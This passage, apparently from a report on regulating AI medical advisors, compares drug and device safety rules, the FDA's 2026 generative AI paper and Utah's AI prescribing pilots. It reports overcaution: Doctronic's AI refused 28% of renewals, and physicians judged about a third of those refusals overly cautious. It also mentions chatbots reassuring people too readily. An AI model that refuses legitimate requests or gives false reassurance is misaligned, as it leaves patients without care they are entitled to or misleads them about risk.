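After RotaShield, the makers of two new rotavirus vaccines ran much larger trials. RotaTeq's included 68,038 infants and Rotarix's included 63,225, and about half the infants in each trial received a placebo. In the RotaTeq trial, six infants given the vaccine and five given placebo developed intussusception within 42 days of a dose. In the Rotarix trial, six given the vaccine and seven given placebo developed it within 31 days.

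These results were good evidence that neither vaccine was as dangerous as RotaShield had appeared to be in the days after a dose, when the risk rose more than twentyfold. But they left considerable uncertainty. RotaTeq's estimated relative risk was 1.6, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 6.4, so the vaccine could have more than halved the risk or increased it sixfold.

Monitoring after approval eventually found a small risk. The CDC estimates that the newer rotavirus vaccines cause one extra case of intussusception for every 20,000 to 100,000 US infants vaccinated. It still recommends them because they prevent far more hospital stays than they cause. A trial of over 60,000 infants can detect a large risk but miss a risk of 1 in 20,000, which would produce fewer than two extra cases in a vaccinated group of about 34,000.

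### The safety rule for diabetes drugs

In 2007, an analysis of earlier trials suggested that rosiglitazone, a widely used diabetes drug, caused heart attacks. The FDA responded the next year with a rule for all new type 2 diabetes drugs, according to *FDA Revamps Safety Testing for new Type 2 Diabetes Drugs* (Mezher, 2020). Companies had to compare the rates of heart attacks, strokes and similar events with and without the new drug. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio had to be below 1.8 before approval and below 1.3 in trials after approval, according to *2020 FDA Guidance for Diabetes Drug Development* (American College of Cardiology, 2021).

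The two limits allowed a drug onto the market before its maker had enough evidence to rule out a smaller increase in risk. Companies could skip the later trial if they had already met the stricter limit. For margins expressed as ratios, and a trial with two equal groups,

total events needed ≈ 42 ÷ (ln limit)²

A drug that is truly no more dangerous than the comparator has a 90% chance of meeting the limit of 1.8 if the trial records about 122 heart attacks, strokes or similar events. For the limit of 1.3, the trial needs about 610. If 2% of patients have such an event each year, the 1.8 limit requires about 6,100 patient-years of follow-up and the 1.3 limit about 30,500, or roughly 10,000 patients followed for three years.

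None of the trials that followed showed that a new drug increased the overall risk of these events, and several showed unexpected benefits. Empagliflozin, for example, reduced deaths from heart disease and stroke by more than a third in its trial, which enrolled patients who already had heart or blood-vessel disease. Saxagliptin passed the test for heart attacks and strokes but raised the share of patients hospitalized for heart failure from 2.8% to 3.5%. Limiting one kind of harm does not protect patients against another, although a large trial can reveal both.

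In 2018, the FDA's advisers were essentially unanimous that the agency should drop the fixed limits, according to Pink Sheet (2018). FDA (2020) announced a draft replacement that covers a wider range of harms. Under the draft, the FDA would ask for at least 4,000 patient-years of experience with the new drug in late-stage trials, including patients who are older or have heart or kidney disease. It would decide on further trials based on any warning signs in that evidence, instead of requiring a large heart study for every drug.

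The 2008 rule may have been useful even though the results were reassuring. Companies may have abandoned riskier drugs because they expected them to fail, and without the rule researchers might never have learned that some of the others protected the heart. But requiring about 600 events for every new drug was expensive when trial after trial found no increase. The new approach costs less, but it depends on a warning sign appearing in less evidence. By the rule of three, 4,000 patient-years without a case can rule out only harms more frequent than about 1 in 1,300 a year. The evidence is even weaker for harms that are common without the drug, because the cases it causes are mixed with ordinary ones.

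### The asthma trials

Long-acting beta-agonists are inhaled drugs that keep the airways open. A large trial of one of them, salmeterol, found 13 deaths from asthma among about 13,000 patients on the drug and three among a similar number on placebo. That is about one extra death for every 1,300 patients over 28 weeks of treatment. Many of these patients were not taking an inhaled steroid, which reduces the inflammation underlying asthma, so doctors wanted to know whether the drugs were safe when combined with an inhaled steroid.

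The FDA required the manufacturers of long-acting beta-agonists to test whether adding these drugs to a steroid increased serious asthma events. In the adult trials, patients took either a steroid alone or both drugs. The companies had to rule out that the combination doubled the rate of these events, defined as a death, a hospital stay, or a breathing emergency that required a tube in the airway.

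A combined analysis of the trials, covering 36,010 patients, found no statistically significant difference in serious events between the combination and the steroid alone. Serious events occurred in 0.66% of patients on the combination and 0.60% of those on the steroid alone (risk ratio 1.09, 95% interval 0.83 to 1.43). Patients on the combination also had 17% fewer asthma attacks that needed stronger treatment. The FDA removed its most prominent warning from the combination products in 2017.

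Nearly all the serious events were hospital stays. Only two patients died from asthma, both in the combination group, which is far too few to show whether the combination affects the risk of dying. The FDA accepted the evidence on hospital stays because a trial large enough to compare deaths alone would have been impractical. Inferring the risk of death from hospital stays is reasonable if the two risks rise and fall together, as they plausibly do in asthma. The inference would be weaker for an AI advisor, which could reduce hospital visits while increasing deaths.

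### Where the comparison with AI advice fails

A drug stays the same after approval. Clozapine is still the molecule the FDA approved in 1989, so researchers could combine decades of blood tests to estimate its risk. But an AI advisor's developer may replace the underlying model several times a year. Even with the same model, changing how the product presents its advice can affect its safety, as the two versions of AI Consult in Kenya suggest. By the time monitoring has measured a rare harm in one version, most users may have moved to another.

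Doctors can also start a drug at a low dose and stop at the first sign of trouble. In alosetron's trials, 29% of patients taking 1 milligram twice a day became constipated, compared with 11% of the small group taking half as much. A single piece of advice can be fatal, and there is no smaller dose of it to try first. A developer can make an advisor more cautious, but the most restrained model in the 2025 version of NOHARM also left out more needed care than any other model.

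Knowing a drug's biology helps regulators decide which harms to look for. Alosetron slows the bowel, so constipation was predictable. Other harms are harder to predict. PML surprised natalizumab's makers, and researchers still don't fully understand how rotavirus vaccines cause bowel obstruction. But a drug's serious harms usually follow a few recognizable patterns, and one type of blood test can protect patients against the best-known danger of clozapine. An AI advisor can be wrong about any disease and any treatment, so no single test could protect its users.

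The restrictions on natalizumab, alosetron and clozapine all depended on doctors, and often on pharmacists, to decide who received the drug. A hospital can similarly decide which staff may use an AI advisor and for which patients. A consumer chatbot has no one in that role. It can ask users whether they are pregnant or take blood thinners, but they may not know or may not answer truthfully. Requiring a doctor's approval would also exclude people who use the chatbot because they can't see a doctor, much as clozapine's paperwork kept some patients from a drug they needed.

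Software has some safety advantages over drugs. A developer can keep a record of every answer and block a dangerous one for all users within hours of discovering it. The FDA learns about many drug injuries from voluntary reports, and people may still have a withdrawn medicine at home. But a developer still has to learn of the harm before it can respond.

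## How are medical devices judged, and what has the FDA proposed for generative AI?

The FDA reviews medical devices, including software, under different rules from drugs, and most devices it clears have never been through a clinical trial. In August 2026, the agency suggested comparing devices that use generative AI with human clinicians, but it didn't say how often such a device could make a severe error.

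### Routes to the US market

US law sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most Class I devices, such as bandages, need no FDA review before sale. Class II devices carry moderate risk and include most AI software that helps doctors read scans. Class III devices, such as heart valves, keep people alive or could cause serious injury if they fail.

The maker of a Class II device usually applies for clearance, often called a 510(k) after its section of the law. The maker must show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, an earlier device legally on sale. Both must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the difference must not raise new kinds of safety questions, and the new device must be as safe and effective as the predicate. Most makers show this with laboratory tests alone.

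A new kind of device has no predicate. If its risk is low or moderate, the maker can use the De Novo route, in which the FDA judges the device on its own merits. Later products can then use that device as their predicate. A Class III device normally needs premarket approval, which requires the maker to provide scientific evidence, usually including clinical trials, that the probable health benefits outweigh the probable risks.

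Clearance is much quicker than full approval, but the FDA compares the device with its predicate instead of directly weighing the device's benefits against its harms. Safety can also decline over a series of clearances, as it can over a series of non-inferiority trials, because each comparison can miss a small loss.

The FDA has authorized more than 1,000 devices that use AI, but most do not use generative AI, according to MedTech Dive. The agency built its rules for devices that stay the same after release, as Sandalow, Adams and Loud (2025) explain in *FDA Oversight*. According to the FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), the agency may also struggle to classify a device whose intended use is unclear. A general health chatbot is one example.

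### How the FDA weighs a device's benefits and risks

FDA guidance lists the factors that reviewers consider for premarket approval and De Novo requests:

- the type and size of the benefit, how likely a patient is to get it, and how long it lasts
- the severity, frequency and duration of each kind of harm, including harm from false alarms and missed diagnoses
- how uncertain the evidence is
- how serious the disease is and what other treatments exist
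- whether warnings, training or other measures can reduce the risk
- how much risk patients would accept for the benefit.

As with drugs, the FDA has no formula for combining these factors. But reviewers consider the severity and frequency of harms separately from the benefit, so an average score can't hide a rare death.

The last factor helped one device win approval after it missed its trial target. The Maestro implant treats obesity by sending electrical pulses to a nerve between the brain and the stomach. In a trial of 233 people, patients with an active implant lost 8.5 percentage points more of their excess weight than those whose implant was switched off, short of the 10-point target. The FDA approved the device in 2015, partly because an FDA-sponsored survey found that some patients would accept the risks of surgery for that much weight loss.

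A developer could survey users of an AI advisor in the same way, but the answers would be harder to interpret. Maestro's patients were weighing one operation against one benefit, while someone who asks a chatbot about a headache today and a drug interaction next month faces risks that nobody can list in advance.

### A defibrillator lead that broke

Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis was a lead, a wire that connects an implanted defibrillator to the heart. It was thinner than earlier leads and so easier for surgeons to insert. In 2004 the FDA approved it as a change to an existing product, without a trial in patients.

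Some of the leads fractured. A broken lead could give a patient repeated, painful shocks for no reason, or fail to deliver a shock that would have saved the patient's life. Medtronic stopped selling the lead in October 2007, after doctors had implanted about 268,000 worldwide. The company estimated that 2.3% failed within 30 months, compared with 0.9% of an older model, though the difference was not yet statistically significant.

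A trial would have needed about 1,700 patients per group, followed for 30 months, to have a 90% chance of detecting that difference. At the estimated failure rates, the new design would have caused about 3,750 extra failures among all 268,000 leads over the same period. A later study at three medical centers found a wider gap. Each year, 2.8% of Fidelis leads failed, compared with 0.4% of the older model. By 2009 Medtronic had identified 13 deaths possibly connected with the leads, including four from operations to remove a lead.

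Developers can replace faulty software without surgery. But they also make frequent changes that help most users a little, such as switching to a model that writes more clearly. Any of these changes could introduce a rare, severe failure. A reviewer who treats each change as a minor variation on an approved product could miss the failure, as the FDA did with the lead.

### Software with no approval step

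US law excludes several kinds of health software from the definition of a device, including administrative tools, many electronic records, programs that encourage a healthy lifestyle, and some software that supports clinicians' decisions. The last exclusion covers only advice to health professionals, so it doesn't apply to a product that tells patients how to treat a disease. The FDA also chooses not to enforce its rules for some low-risk software that does count as a device. Developers can sell software in any of these categories without FDA review.

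The developer is usually the first to judge whether a product needs review. Dexcom, which makes glucose monitors, said one of its features did not require a submission to the FDA before release, according to MedTech Dive.

The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI leaves open whether any particular function counts as a device, so it doesn't settle which products need review (Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). Many of the chatbots that people consult about their health may therefore never undergo the tests the paper describes.

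### The FDA's risk grid

The FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* on 18 August 2026 with 26 questions for the public. The paper states that it is neither draft nor final guidance and does not set out what evidence the agency expects from developers.

The paper describes a grid for judging the risk of each function. One axis is how far the function directs or takes action. Its four levels are information that doesn't direct the user, information that does, action under a clinician's supervision, and fully autonomous action. The other is how severe the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output.

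Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives several of the FDA's examples of device risk. Suggesting hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy is low-risk, but advising someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department is high-risk, even though the device only provides information. When a device acts autonomously, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is less risky than ordering clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke.

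The FDA would judge how directive an answer is by its content, so adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction would not lower its rating. It would also look at whole conversations, because a chatbot may begin with general information and end by telling the user what to do. It is considering a higher rating for functions patients use, since patients may be less able to spot a wrong answer, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

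The grid separates dangerous functions from harmless ones, which an average score can't do, but it only partly accounts for how often harm occurs. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares it with the usual method of rating a device by the severity and probability of harm. More autonomy makes harm more likely because fewer people can catch a wrong output. However, two chatbots that advise people with chest pain would occupy the same place on the grid even if one gave wrong answers a hundred times as often.

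A general health chatbot is also hard to place on the grid, because the same product answers questions about both poison ivy and chest pain. A rating based on its typical question would overlook the dangerous ones, but if the worst question set the rating, nearly every such chatbot would land in the high-risk corner. Covington notes that the FDA hasn't said how closely it would scrutinize products in each part of the grid, or how the grid relates to Classes I to III.

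### Benchmarks and clinical confirmation

The FDA is considering a "competency-based" approach, modeled on how doctors are trained and licensed. The agency reasons that nobody can test a chatbot on every question, just as nobody tests medical students on every case they might meet. It would assess the finished product, including its instructions and safeguards, not just the underlying model.

The first stage is benchmarking, which doesn't involve treating patients. Innolitics lists ten elements, of which each device would face those relevant to its use:

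| Group | What the tests would cover |
|---|---|
| Safety | Recognizing emergencies, staying within the intended use, admitting uncertainty |
| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge, gathering information, calculations such as doses, communication |
| Generalizability | Consistency across repeated or reworded questions, results for different groups of patients |
| Agents only | Planning, recognizing tool errors, pausing for human approval before irreversible steps |

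Several of these tests address weaknesses of earlier benchmarks, such as asking each question only once. Testers would also check whether a chatbot reassures people too readily, as Scott Winters alleges ChatGPT did to him. Unnecessary refusals would count as failures, so a developer couldn't get a good safety score by making the product refuse every difficult question.

The FDA would count both under-escalation (failing to send someone who needs urgent care) and over-escalation (sending someone who doesn't need it). Adding the two together could hide missed emergencies, the more dangerous mistake. Suppose 50 of 1,000 users have an emergency. One advisor misses five emergencies and sends 20 other people to hospital unnecessarily, making 25 errors. Another misses one emergency and sends 60 people unnecessarily, making 61 errors. The first makes fewer errors overall but misses five times as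 many emergencies, so the FDA would need to set separate limits or decide how many unnecessary visits are as bad as one missed emergency.

Benchmarks can't show how a device works in practice, so the FDA would add clinical confirmation. The paper describes five kinds, in order of increasing rigor and exposure of patients:

1. Retrospective evaluation, which runs the device on information from past patients.
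2. Shadow deployment, which runs it during real care but hides its answers from the people giving and receiving that care.
3. Standardized patient interactions, in which trained actors play patients.
4. Clinician adjudication, in which clinicians judge how the device handled real cases.
5. Prospective studies, which follow patients forward in time and may be randomized trials.

Not every device would need a prospective study. Records and shadow deployment are less rigorous, but they have an advantage in studying rare errors because they can supply tens of thousands of cases without putting anyone at risk. Actors can't realistically play that many patients. However, neither records nor shadow deployment shows whether a patient would have followed the advice and come to harm.

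Someone also has to grade all those answers. Innolitics, which is paid to help companies through FDA review, suggests having experts grade 1,000 reports instead of 10,000, then using those grades to train an AI judge to grade the rest. However, if 1 report in 1,000 contained a severe error, the experts' sample would contain only about one example for training the judge. The FDA would accept an AI judge only if it were independent of both the device's maker and the developer of the underlying model.

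### Is it enough to match a median clinician?

The FDA suggests comparing many devices with a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice", according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). The question might then be whether the device performs "as well as, or better than, a reference clinician", in the words of the FDA's paper, quoted in Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026).

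That wording leaves unclear whether the device has to match the clinician's average, rate of severe errors, or both. Suppose a reference clinician handles the same 10,000 consultations as advisors A and B.

| | Average score | Severe errors | Matches the clinician's average? | Matches the clinician on severe errors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference clinician | 89 | 5 | | |
| Advisor A | 89.91 | 10 | Yes | No |
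| Advisor B | 88 | 0 | No | Yes |

If only the average counts, A passes and B fails. If only severe errors count, the verdicts reverse, and if both count, neither passes.

The FDA's separate group of safety tests lets it examine severe errors directly. But a developer could still average the results within that group, so the comparison limits rare severe harms only if the FDA requires a separate comparison of severe errors.

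Using the median physician as the benchmark causes a further problem when errors are rare. In Wu and colleagues' randomized study, each physician handled six cases. If every physician made severe errors in 1% of cases, about 94% of them would make none in the study. The median physician would then appear to make no severe errors, and an advisor that made even one would look worse.

Combining all the physicians' cases avoids this problem but measures the average error rate, which may differ from the median physician's. Suppose 90 of 100 doctors make severe errors in 0.5% of cases and the other ten make them in 5.5%. The median is 0.5% and the average is 1%. An advisor with a rate of 0.8% is worse than the median doctor. Yet if it replaced all 100 doctors, and each had handled the same number of cases, severe errors would fall by a fifth. Patients of the ten worst doctors would be much safer,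 but everyone else would face a higher risk.

A panel would probably set a higher standard than one clinician, because its members can correct each other. If three doctors each erred in 10% of cases and their mistakes were independent, a majority would be wrong in only 2.8%. Real doctors make some of the same mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller.

The FDA also raises two comparisons that depend on how people use the device. It could test a clinician and the device working together, which makes sense if a clinician will check every answer. It could also compare the device with the care patients would otherwise get, such as a doctor's unaided judgement, a delayed specialist review or no care at all, according to Wilson Sonsini, a law firm. No care at all can be a very low standard, as the NOHARM results show.

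The paper sets no binding limit on severe errors, since it sets no requirements for evidence. The detailed summaries by Innolitics and Wilson Sonsini don't mention even an example of a maximum rate. Lenz criticizes the paper for not discussing how developers should set the requirements behind their pass marks, and argues that this question should come before the choice of tests. The FDA also asks the public how large the confirmation studies should be, but nobody can answer that for rare harms without first setting a limit on severe errors.

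The paper doesn't replace the ordinary legal standard, though. If a device needed full approval, its manufacturer would still have to show that the benefits outweighed the risks, no matter how well the device compared with a median clinician.

### What the public told the FDA

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely different advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Doctors' groups asked the agency to hold developers accountable. The American Medical Association (AMA) also called for risk-based oversight that still supports innovation.

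The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, representing industry, supports the idea of a two-axis grid but wants clear criteria and worked examples for placing a device on it. It warns that if a small change in a device's description brought much heavier requirements, developers would design products to fit the categories instead of reducing risk. It also prefers tests of specific tasks, which should help reveal rare severe harms, to a general judgement of "competency".

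The Chamber also objects to rating products for patients as riskier just because patients use them. It argues that a tool that prepares someone for a doctor's appointment is safer than one that recommends an immediate change of medicine. This is reasonable, but a higher rating for patients' tools still seems justified where no clinician checks the advice. The health workers in Kenya and Nigeria also filtered advice poorly, which is a reason to rate some tools for clinicians as riskier.

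Patients also submitted comments, according to Reuter. At an FDA meeting on generative AI in November 2024, patient advocate Cordovano said patients were at "a complete disadvantage" because they didn't know where AI was influencing their care. Cordovano cited a survey in which about 91% of patients wanted to be told, according to MedTech Dive. Speakers at the meeting's public hearing also called for stronger regulation of consumer health devices that use generative AI, according to FDA minutes.

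Some lawyers doubt that the FDA has authority over devices that can do a doctor's job, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. In the United States, the states license doctors and the FDA regulates products, and an autonomous AI advisor could fall under either. In its paper, the FDA deliberately leaves open whether it would need new powers.

### The first cleared device with a language model

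Developers can still use the existing routes while the FDA considers its approach to generative AI. On 23 December 2025, the FDA cleared UpDoc, which Innolitics describes as the first cleared agent that uses a large language model. UpDoc was cleared through the 510(k) route, which means the FDA found it substantially equivalent to an earlier device.

According to Innolitics, UpDoc uses a language model for conversation but a fixed protocol for medical decisions, under a clinician's supervision. In a design like this, the model might ask a patient for recent blood sugar readings, while doctor-approved rules set the insulin dose. The developer can test those rules much more thoroughly than free-form advice, because the same readings always produce the same dose.

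This greatly reduces the number of ways the device can cause severe harm, but some remain. If the model recorded a reading of 110 as 210, the rules could work correctly and still produce a dangerous dose. The model might also overlook a symptom that the rules don't cover. UpDoc's clearance shows that a narrow, supervised product can pass under existing regulations, but it is a poor precedent for a chatbot that chooses its own advice on any medical subject.

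### Europe and the United Kingdom

In the European Union, independent organizations called notified bodies assess most medical software before sale. The software's risk class depends largely on the worst harm that a decision based on it could cause. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is normally Class IIa, but it is Class IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in health, and Class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Like the FDA's consequences axis, this classification does not consider how often the software is wrong. EU law requires a device's risks to be acceptable when weighed against its benefits, but sets no maximum rate of severe errors. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed changes that would put some software in lower classes.

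Great Britain still uses rules based on older EU law, under which much medical software is in Class I and its maker can certify it without an outside assessment. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency has said it intends to move some of this software into higher classes. The agency also runs the AI Airlock, a program in which developers and regulators work out how to test new AI devices, and in 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on new rules. In the EU, Great Britain and the United States, the maker's intended purpose largely determines whether software counts as a device, so a general chatbot can avoid assessment even if millions of people ask it for medical advice.

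## Can approval in stages catch rare harms in time?

An approver can release an AI advisor in stages, starting with a few hundred closely supervised patients and relaxing the supervision if the results are good. This catches errors that occur in one case in a hundred, but it usually misses those that occur in one in ten thousand. Catching the rarer errors depends on monitoring after release, which works only if someone connects the harm with the advice.

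### How staged release works

A typical release has four stages:

1. In shadow use, the advisor runs on real cases with its answers hidden.
2. Under full review, a clinician checks every answer before it reaches the patient.
3. Under retrospective review, answers go straight to patients and a clinician checks them later, at first in every case and then in a sample.
4. In wider use, the approver relies mainly on monitoring for complaints and injuries.

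The approver decides in advance which results would move the product to the next stage, return it to an earlier one or end the release.

Releasing an advisor to a few users first limits how many people it harms before the developer learns of the harm. Suppose an advisor severely harms 1 user in 10,000, and the developer hears of each harm a month after it happens. With a million users a day, the advisor would harm about 3,000 people in that month, compared with about three if it had 1,000 users a day.

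### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah uses stages like these to test AI that prescribes drugs. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive a state rule for one company for up to 12 months, with at most two extensions, if the agency that enforces the rule agrees, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

In the first pilot, run by a company called Doctronic, an AI checks for side effects and drug interactions, then decides whether to renew a prescription that a doctor has already written. The AI in Nolla Health's pilot, which began in the fall of 2026, goes further by diagnosing acne and choosing the first treatment. The table lists Doctronic's original terms, from the Stanford Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* and Healthesystems, and Nolla's terms, from ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot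 Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

| Physician's role | Doctronic (renewals) | Nolla (new acne prescriptions) |
|---|---|---|
| Approves each prescription before the pharmacy gets it | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Reviews prescriptions afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Second stage, covering 500 patients |
| Reviews periodically | Monthly | Weekly, in a sample |

Some accounts of Nolla's pilot count the first 100 patients among the 500.

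A pilot like Nolla's can leave the first stage only if physicians agree with at least 95% of the AI's decisions and the AI misses no "hard stops", which are facts, such as pregnancy, that require it to refuse or call in a physician. If a patient suffers a severe injury, the company must tell the state within 24 hours, and physicians go back to approving every prescription. The state can also end a pilot at any time.

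Because the 95% rule is an average, it gives minor and serious disagreements equal weight. It allows 25 disagreements in 500 cases, whether the physician preferred a different cream or thought the AI had missed a cancer. The hard-stop rule is much stricter, but it covers only dangers listed in advance.

If reviewers find no severe errors in 500 of Nolla's patients, the upper bound on the rate of severe errors is still about 1 in 170 by the rule of three. For Doctronic's original 1,250 patients, it would be about 1 in 420. The next table gives the chance that reviewers find no severe errors, assuming they recognize every one they see.

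| True rate of severe error | After 100 patients | After 500 patients | After 1,250 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.7% | Almost 0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 61% | 29% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 95% | 88% |

An advisor that makes a severe error in one case in a hundred would almost certainly make at least one such error in 500 patients. Advisor A, with its rate of one in a thousand, would probably make none.

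Auditing only a sample of prescriptions can miss rare severe errors. Utah's rules require later audits to cover at least 10% of prescriptions. If an AI makes ten severe errors in 10,000 prescriptions, a random 10% sample has a 35% chance of containing none of them.

It is unclear how much evidence Doctronic's second phase will provide. The state says a clinician reviews renewals soon after the AI issues them, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check only 10% of cases in that phase. If it checked 100 of the 1,000 patients and found nothing wrong, the upper bound from that phase would be 3%, compared with 0.3% if it checked all 1,000.

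Utah has since tightened Doctronic's first phase. Originally all the drugs could advance together after 250 prescriptions, so a rarely used type might have advanced with almost no evidence. Now each group of drugs needs 250 prescriptions of its own. This is better, but even if none of a group's 250 prescriptions causes harm, the upper bound on its harm rate is about 1 in 80. The bound is higher if the same patients account for many of the prescriptions, and Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle said many people return for a second or third.

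Utah may soon stop treating later checks as adequate supervision. In November 2026, its AI office published a draft law that would exclude sampling, checks made after the advice has reached the patient, and review by a clinician with too many cases or too little time from "meaningful review", according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). Products without meaningful review could operate only under temporary agreements like Doctronic's and Nolla's.

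### What the renewal pilot has found

In the first five months, Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of the recommended renewals, so the second physician agreed with the AI in about two-thirds of the cases they reviewed. Counting a renewal as sound if either physician approves makes the AI look better than requiring both to approve. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the sample was small. The state has begun an independent evaluation.

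The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that after about three months, none of the AI's disagreements with physicians had a risk rating above "minor-to-moderate", and the state had heard of no serious safety incidents. But physicians were still approving every renewal, so the lack of incidents is evidence about the AI and the physicians together. An outside team that tried to make the system misbehave found potential vulnerabilities, though the state thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

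The AI's most frequent fault was excessive caution. It declined to renew in 28% of cases, and physicians judged 31% of those refusals, or about 9% of all requests, to be overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, said the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That would help many patients, and the benefit would show up quickly, but any added harm would be harder to detect. If 1 in 500 of the extra renewals were dangerous, the change would add fewer than two dangerous renewals per 10,000 requests, and another 250-case review would probably find none of them.

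The state does not yet have robust evidence that the pilot helps patients, because it scheduled most measures of benefit for later phases. That sequence protects patients, but it means nobody can yet weigh the benefit against the harm.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter calling for the pilot to be suspended. The board also complained that it had not heard of the agreement beforehand (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state refused because a physician was reviewing every renewal, according to the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). That is a good answer for the first phase, but it doesn't apply to the later ones. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards.

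### What a short list of drugs achieves

Nolla's main protection against severe harm is its list of permitted drugs. The AI can prescribe only treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It can't prescribe isotretinoin, an acne pill that causes severe birth defects, or any other oral drug. The pilot also excludes minors, people with severe acne, and anyone who is pregnant or breastfeeding. If the AI chose the wrong cream for all 500 patients, the usual result would be sore skin and wasted money.

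The list can't prevent errors of omission. If a spot on someone's face is an early skin cancer, using any cream on the list delays the diagnosis.

Doctronic's list is far more varied, with about 190 drugs, including psychiatric medicines and birth control. The state has removed two since the pilot began, one of them flecainide, which controls the heart's rhythm but can also trigger dangerous rhythms. Pavelle hopes to add injectable drugs for diabetes once the company has shown that the system is safe. A clean record with blood pressure pills would not help much in judging the danger of a mistake with insulin, so each addition needs its own evidence.

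A general chatbot can't get the same protection without becoming much less useful, because people value being able to ask it about anything.

### Less evidence before release, more after it

According to Covington (2026), the FDA asked in its August discussion paper whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for robust monitoring afterwards. Earlier FDA guidance already allowed data collected after release to settle remaining questions about a device's effectiveness, but Lenz writes that the agency has in practice been reluctant to make this trade.

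The case for approval in stages is that testing before release can't settle how rare severe harms are. Another 500 clean cases would lower Nolla's upper bound from 1 in 170 to 1 in 330, still far from 1 in 10,000. Use by real patients provides more cases and more realistic questions. Delay can also cause deaths. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that patients' failure to take their medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that difficulty getting prescriptions accounts for about 30% of the problem. If that share applied to deaths, it would be 37,500 a year. Doctronic has an interest in a large figure, and nobody has shown that its AI prevents any of these deaths, but preventing even a small fraction would matter.

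But patients would bear the extra risk while the evidence accumulates, some without knowing it. Manufacturers would be responsible for the monitoring, according to MedTech Dive, although they lose money if it finds a serious problem. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer, told MedTech Dive that the FDA may end up "heavily relying on the companies themselves to provide updates". Withdrawing a product also becomes harder once people depend on it, as the protests over alosetron showed.

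The disagreement is largely about whether monitoring would find the harm. Accepting less evidence before release and relying on monitoring afterward may be reasonable for harms that doctors can quickly trace to the advice, such as poisoning from a wrong dose. But for harms that look like ordinary illness, such as a heart attack after false reassurance, the FDA could give up that evidence and learn little from monitoring.

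### Counting harms as they happen

In September 2025, the FDA asked the public what should trigger a new assessment of an AI device already in use, according to Crowell & Moring. One possible trigger is a signal from a sequential test, which vaccine-safety monitors use to check for side effects week by week.

If a monitor checks for harm every week with an ordinary statistical test, each check has up to a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one false alarm over a year is probably far higher than 5%. Testing only at the end of the year would avoid this but leave patients exposed to any harm until then. A sequential test accounts for the repeated checks by setting a higher threshold for raising an alarm.

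In a simple version, monitors compare n, the number of harms so far, with μ, the number they would expect if the product were harmless. To look for a doubling of the risk, they calculate

likelihood ratio = 2ⁿ × e^(−μ)

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observed count is if the product doubles the risk than if it has no effect. The monitors raise the alarm when the ratio reaches 20. If the product has no effect on the risk, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1 in 20, however often they check.

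Suppose 10,000 people a week ask an AI advisor about their symptoms, and records of similar patients suggest that one of them would normally need intensive care soon afterwards. These numbers are invented.

| Week | Expected so far | Observed so far | Likelihood ratio | Count needed for an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 4.3 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 6.4 | 9 |
| 4 | 4 | 11 | 37.5 | 11 |

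The alarm comes in week 4. An ordinary test would have raised it in week 3, when the count reached seven, but it would also raise more false alarms. Either way, the monitors would have to read the cases, because the advisor may simply have attracted sicker users that month.

If the advisor doubles the risk, this test takes roughly nine weeks on average to detect it. By then about 18 people have needed intensive care, half of whom would have needed it anyway. If the advisor raises the risk by only 20%, the test will usually never detect the increase. Monitors could design the test to look for a 20% increase instead, but it would then need about 160 expected cases, which would take three years at one a week.

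A product with many more users would reach 160 expected cases sooner, but the expected count would have to be very accurate. People who ask a chatbot about chest pain are more likely than average to be having a heart attack. If monitors underestimated these users' normal risk by a fifth, a test this sensitive would eventually flag a harmless advisor as harmful.

### Why harm from AI advice can escape the count

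A sequential test counts only the harms reported to monitors, and harms from AI advice are likely to go unreported, especially harms from omissions. If monitors hear of half the harms but base the expected count on complete records, the observed count will match the expected count even when the risk has doubled.

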